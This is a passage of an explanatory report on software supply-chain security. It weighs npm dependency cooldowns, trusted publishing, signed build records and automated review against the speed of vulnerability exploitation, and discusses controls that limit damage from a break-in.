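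A released fix protects only the people who install it. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes a study by the credit-rating company Moody's, which found that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to use and 107 days to patch others. The data date from February 2026, so they mostly describe the period before the surge in AI-found flaws. Until an organisation installs a fix, attackers can use the fix to work out an exploit, as Pedhapati's model did for Chrome. The release of a fix can therefore temporarily increase the danger to organisations that update slowly.

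Few flaws need an urgent response. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) find in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that attacks concentrate on a small subset of flaws, so defenders can put those first. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. According to Garrity, CISA now advises US agencies to patch within as little as three days when, for example, attackers are already using a flaw or could automate an attack on it.

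### Protecting trusted software

Each organisation has to install its own patches, but a package registry can protect millions of users by changing one default. GitHub, which runs npm, made several such changes in 2026.

A **dependency cooldown** is a rule to install new versions of outside software only after a waiting period. Since July, GitHub's update tool Dependabot has waited three days before proposing a new version, because registries usually remove malicious versions of popular packages within hours (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026, in which a cooldown could have kept out most of the malicious versions that were quickly removed. The review could not include attacks that nobody noticed, so it probably somewhat overstates how well cooldowns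 work.

Cooldowns also raise the attacker's costs. In the earlier invented example, a successful account takeover cost $110,000 when half of all malicious releases lasted long enough to be useful. If every target waited three days and only one release in twenty lasted that long, the cost would rise to $1.1 million.

But a cooldown doesn't protect against an attacker who can stay hidden until it ends. Both the XZ backdoor and the altered SolarWinds update went unnoticed for more than a month. Waiting also works only if somebody examines the new version in the meantime. Security companies and automated scanners do this without deploying the software, but users raised the alarm about Axios, and if everyone waited, there would be fewer early users to notice a problem.

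**Trusted publishing** replaces the long-lived tokens that attackers often target. Many projects keep such a token in an automated publishing process, and anyone who copies it can publish too. Instead, a maintainer tells npm which repository and process may publish the package, and npm gives that process a short-lived credential for each release, as Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* describes. This would prevent many of the credential thefts in Valsorda's survey, but it does not stop someone who controls the maintainer's account or repository.

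A **signed build record** shows which source code and which automated process produced a package. It can expose a version that an attacker built elsewhere, but only if somebody checks the record before installing the package. It doesn't show whether the source code was harmless or the build process was clean, so the altered product in an attack like the one on SolarWinds could have carried a valid record.

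Attackers got past both defences in the June attack on Red Hat, which affected more than 30 packages. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the attackers used a compromised maintainer account to add a counterfeit release process to the genuine repository. npm accepted the resulting packages, which carried valid build records. Red Hat said it used the packages only for internal development and had found no effect on customers, according to Open Source For You's *GitHub Trusted Publishing Bypassed In Red Hat npm Attack*.

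Trusted publishing also had a flaw. In October the security company Bloom Security disclosed that npm had identified trusted repositories by name rather than by a permanent number, so anyone who gained control of a name could also gain the trust attached to it. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that the flaw affected more than 1,500 packages and that an attacker would not have needed stolen credentials. GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report. Most of the affected packages were minor, with about 10 million downloads in total, an average of fewer than 7,000 each. The design error was still serious, because GitHub had been urging maintainers to adopt the system for its security.

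**Automated review** of new versions can catch what the other defences miss if the tool reads the new code itself. Such a tool can find an obvious password stealer at once, though it may miss a subtle flaw that an infiltrator has disguised as a mistake. The most familiar tool, *npm audit*, instead compares a project's packages with a list of published warnings. Aleinikov (2026), in *npm Supply Chain Attack Mitigation That Actually Works*, points out that a version released twenty minutes ago has no warnings yet, so the result will look clean.

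False alarms limit this kind of review. Suppose a registry receives 10,000 new versions a day, 20 of them malicious (these figures are invented). A reviewer that catches 95% of the malicious versions and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 119 alarms, about 100 of them false. A small team could check 119 packages a day, but not within minutes, so automated review works best with a cooldown that gives people time to check.

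Demand for such checks is growing because AI agents now install software too. Adebayo reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to 350 on a developer's. Bloom sells protection against this risk, but even a fraction of that many packages would be too many for a person to examine.

The other main npm changes of 2026 obstruct particular steps in an attack. GitHub describes them all, and its *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) details the change to install scripts, programs that run automatically when someone installs a package.

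| Change | Who gets it | What it obstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Staged publishing (May) | Maintainers who choose it | Publishing with a stolen token alone, since a person must approve each release |
| 72-hour lock after a change of email address or use of a recovery code (June) | High-impact accounts | Publishing straight after taking over an account |
| Install scripts off by default (July) | Users of npm version 12 | Malicious code that runs during installation |

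The first Shai-Hulud worm relied on install scripts, so turning them off helps, but it would not have stopped the malicious versions of debug and chalk, which ran inside web pages. npm version 12 also begins to phase out tokens that let their holder skip two-factor authentication, according to *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026). Maintainers still have to turn on staged publishing, the strongest protection against account takeover, themselves.

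### Updating at once or waiting

Cooldowns delay updates that security teams have long told people to install immediately. The risk of waiting depends on how soon attackers use a newly published flaw.

*State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that 28.96% of 2025's exploited flaws were under attack by the day they were published. Updating at once cannot undo those attacks, but it protects organisations that the attackers have not reached yet. It matters most for these flaws because somebody already has a working exploit. Garrity cautions that the publication date only approximates when defenders learn of a flaw, and that not all of these flaws were zero-days.

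Other counts give very different results. Heaton's *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (2026) analysed CISA's list of exploited flaws, and CrowdSec's *Exploitation in 2026* (2026) used reports from 500,000 servers that run the company's software.

| Count | Exploited flaws | Under attack by publication day | Under attack within about a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaton | 1,656 | 13% | 23% |
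| Garrity, 2025 | 884 | 29% | 29–38% |
| Garrity, first half of 2026 | 495 | 23% | 23–39% |
| CrowdSec | 332 | 36% (within one day) | 63% |

Garrity's weekly figures are ranges because the published data group together the first 31 days. Heaton's figures are probably too low, since an attack can be confirmed long after it happens. CrowdSec's are probably too high for flaws in general, because it can see attacks only on flaws that its software can detect. A company that delays every update by a week will therefore be late for between a quarter and nearly two-thirds of the flaws that attackers use.

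The delay stops most malicious releases. The malicious versions of debug and chalk were available for about two hours, and those of Axios for under three. Even a one-day wait would have avoided them, and a week leaves plenty of time to discover others that take longer to detect.

In an invented example comparing the two risks, attackers exploit ten flaws a year in a company's packages within a week of publication, and leaving one open for that week carries a 1% chance of a break-in. Two of the company's packages also have a malicious release each year, and if the company updates at once, it has a 5% chance of installing each one before its removal. One in twenty malicious releases is disguised as a security fix.

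| Policy | Break-ins through known flaws in ten years | Break-ins through malicious releases in ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One-week delay | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One-week delay, except for security fixes | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With these figures, delaying every update only trades one risk for the other. If an unpatched flaw carried a 3% chance of a break-in, delaying every update would be three times as bad as not delaying any. Delaying all updates except security fixes does far better in both cases, because security fixes are a small share of updates and attackers can rarely pass off a malicious release as one. None of these policies helps against zero-day attacks that come before the fix, or against a backdoor that stays hidden for months.

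Exempting security fixes from the cooldown has weaknesses too. Some developers fix flaws without labelling the update as a security fix, so the cooldown will delay it while attackers study the change. An attacker may also try to pass off a malicious version as an urgent fix. An exemption should therefore depend on a warning from an independent database rather than on the publisher's description, and a person should review the most important updates before deployment.

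The conflict is also limited, because a company can patch its firewall the same day and still wait a week for new npm packages. Firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network were the most common targets in Garrity's data for 2025, and systems for running websites were the most common in the first half of 2026. Open-source software came third in 2025, so defenders do have to choose for some flaws. But an organisation that takes the median 87 days to patch an exploited flaw would gain much more from shortening the other 80 days than from removing a one-week wait.

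### Limiting damage from either route

Some defences limit what attackers can do once they are inside, whether they came in through a zero-day or a corrupted package, so attackers gain little by switching routes. Suppose a company expects $1 million of damage a year from each route. Blocking one route completely saves at most $1 million, and less if the attackers turn to the other. A control that reduces the damage from every break-in by 60% saves $1.2 million.

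Provos studied public accounts of breaches and estimated that three controls would have impeded about 65% of them: physical security keys for logging in, a block on unapproved outgoing connections and a block on unapproved programs. This is the best figure available for these controls, but it is one person's judgement after the fact, and attackers may find ways around them. Provos gives stronger evidence for security keys. Google began using them around 2010 and has reported no successful phishing of an employee's credentials since.

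Restricting outgoing connections works against both zero-day exploits and supply-chain attacks because most attackers need to fetch more code or send stolen data out. Provos argues that it would have made Log4Shell far less harmful, even on unpatched machines, because the attacks that mattered had to download more code. The same restriction would interfere with a package that steals passwords. But ChainDrop could fall back on GitHub to store stolen data, and many companies have to allow connections to GitHub. GitHub is testing a tool that records outgoing traffic from automated builds, and plans to let users block it later.

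If the Axios maintainer's computer had allowed only approved programs, he could not have installed the fake meeting software. The same restriction would do much less against the malicious Axios package, which ran inside programs its victims had already approved. Security keys have a similar limit, because they prevent password theft but not the misuse of a computer that is already logged in.

Restricted privileges and separated networks reduce the number of systems one break-in can reach. NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords, so patching alone could not contain it, but barriers between parts of a network could have slowed it. Keeping signing keys away from any machine that downloads outside packages would remove the danger OpenAI faced from the malicious version of Axios.

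The same idea applies to data. Provos describes a system in which a support worker can open a customer's record only while handling a request from that customer. An attacker who takes over the worker's account gets a few records instead of the whole database. In 2020, by contrast, attackers who tricked their way into Twitter's internal tools were able to hijack more than 130 prominent accounts, because the tools could reach any user's account.

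These measures have existed for years, but few organisations use them all, mainly because setting them up required scarce specialists. Provos thinks one engineer with AI assistance can now do most of the work of restricting outgoing traffic, which used to need several senior people. He gives no measured costs, and somebody still has to maintain the list of exceptions. A company with little money could start with the machines that build its software and hold its publishing credentials, because a break-in there can also harm its customers.
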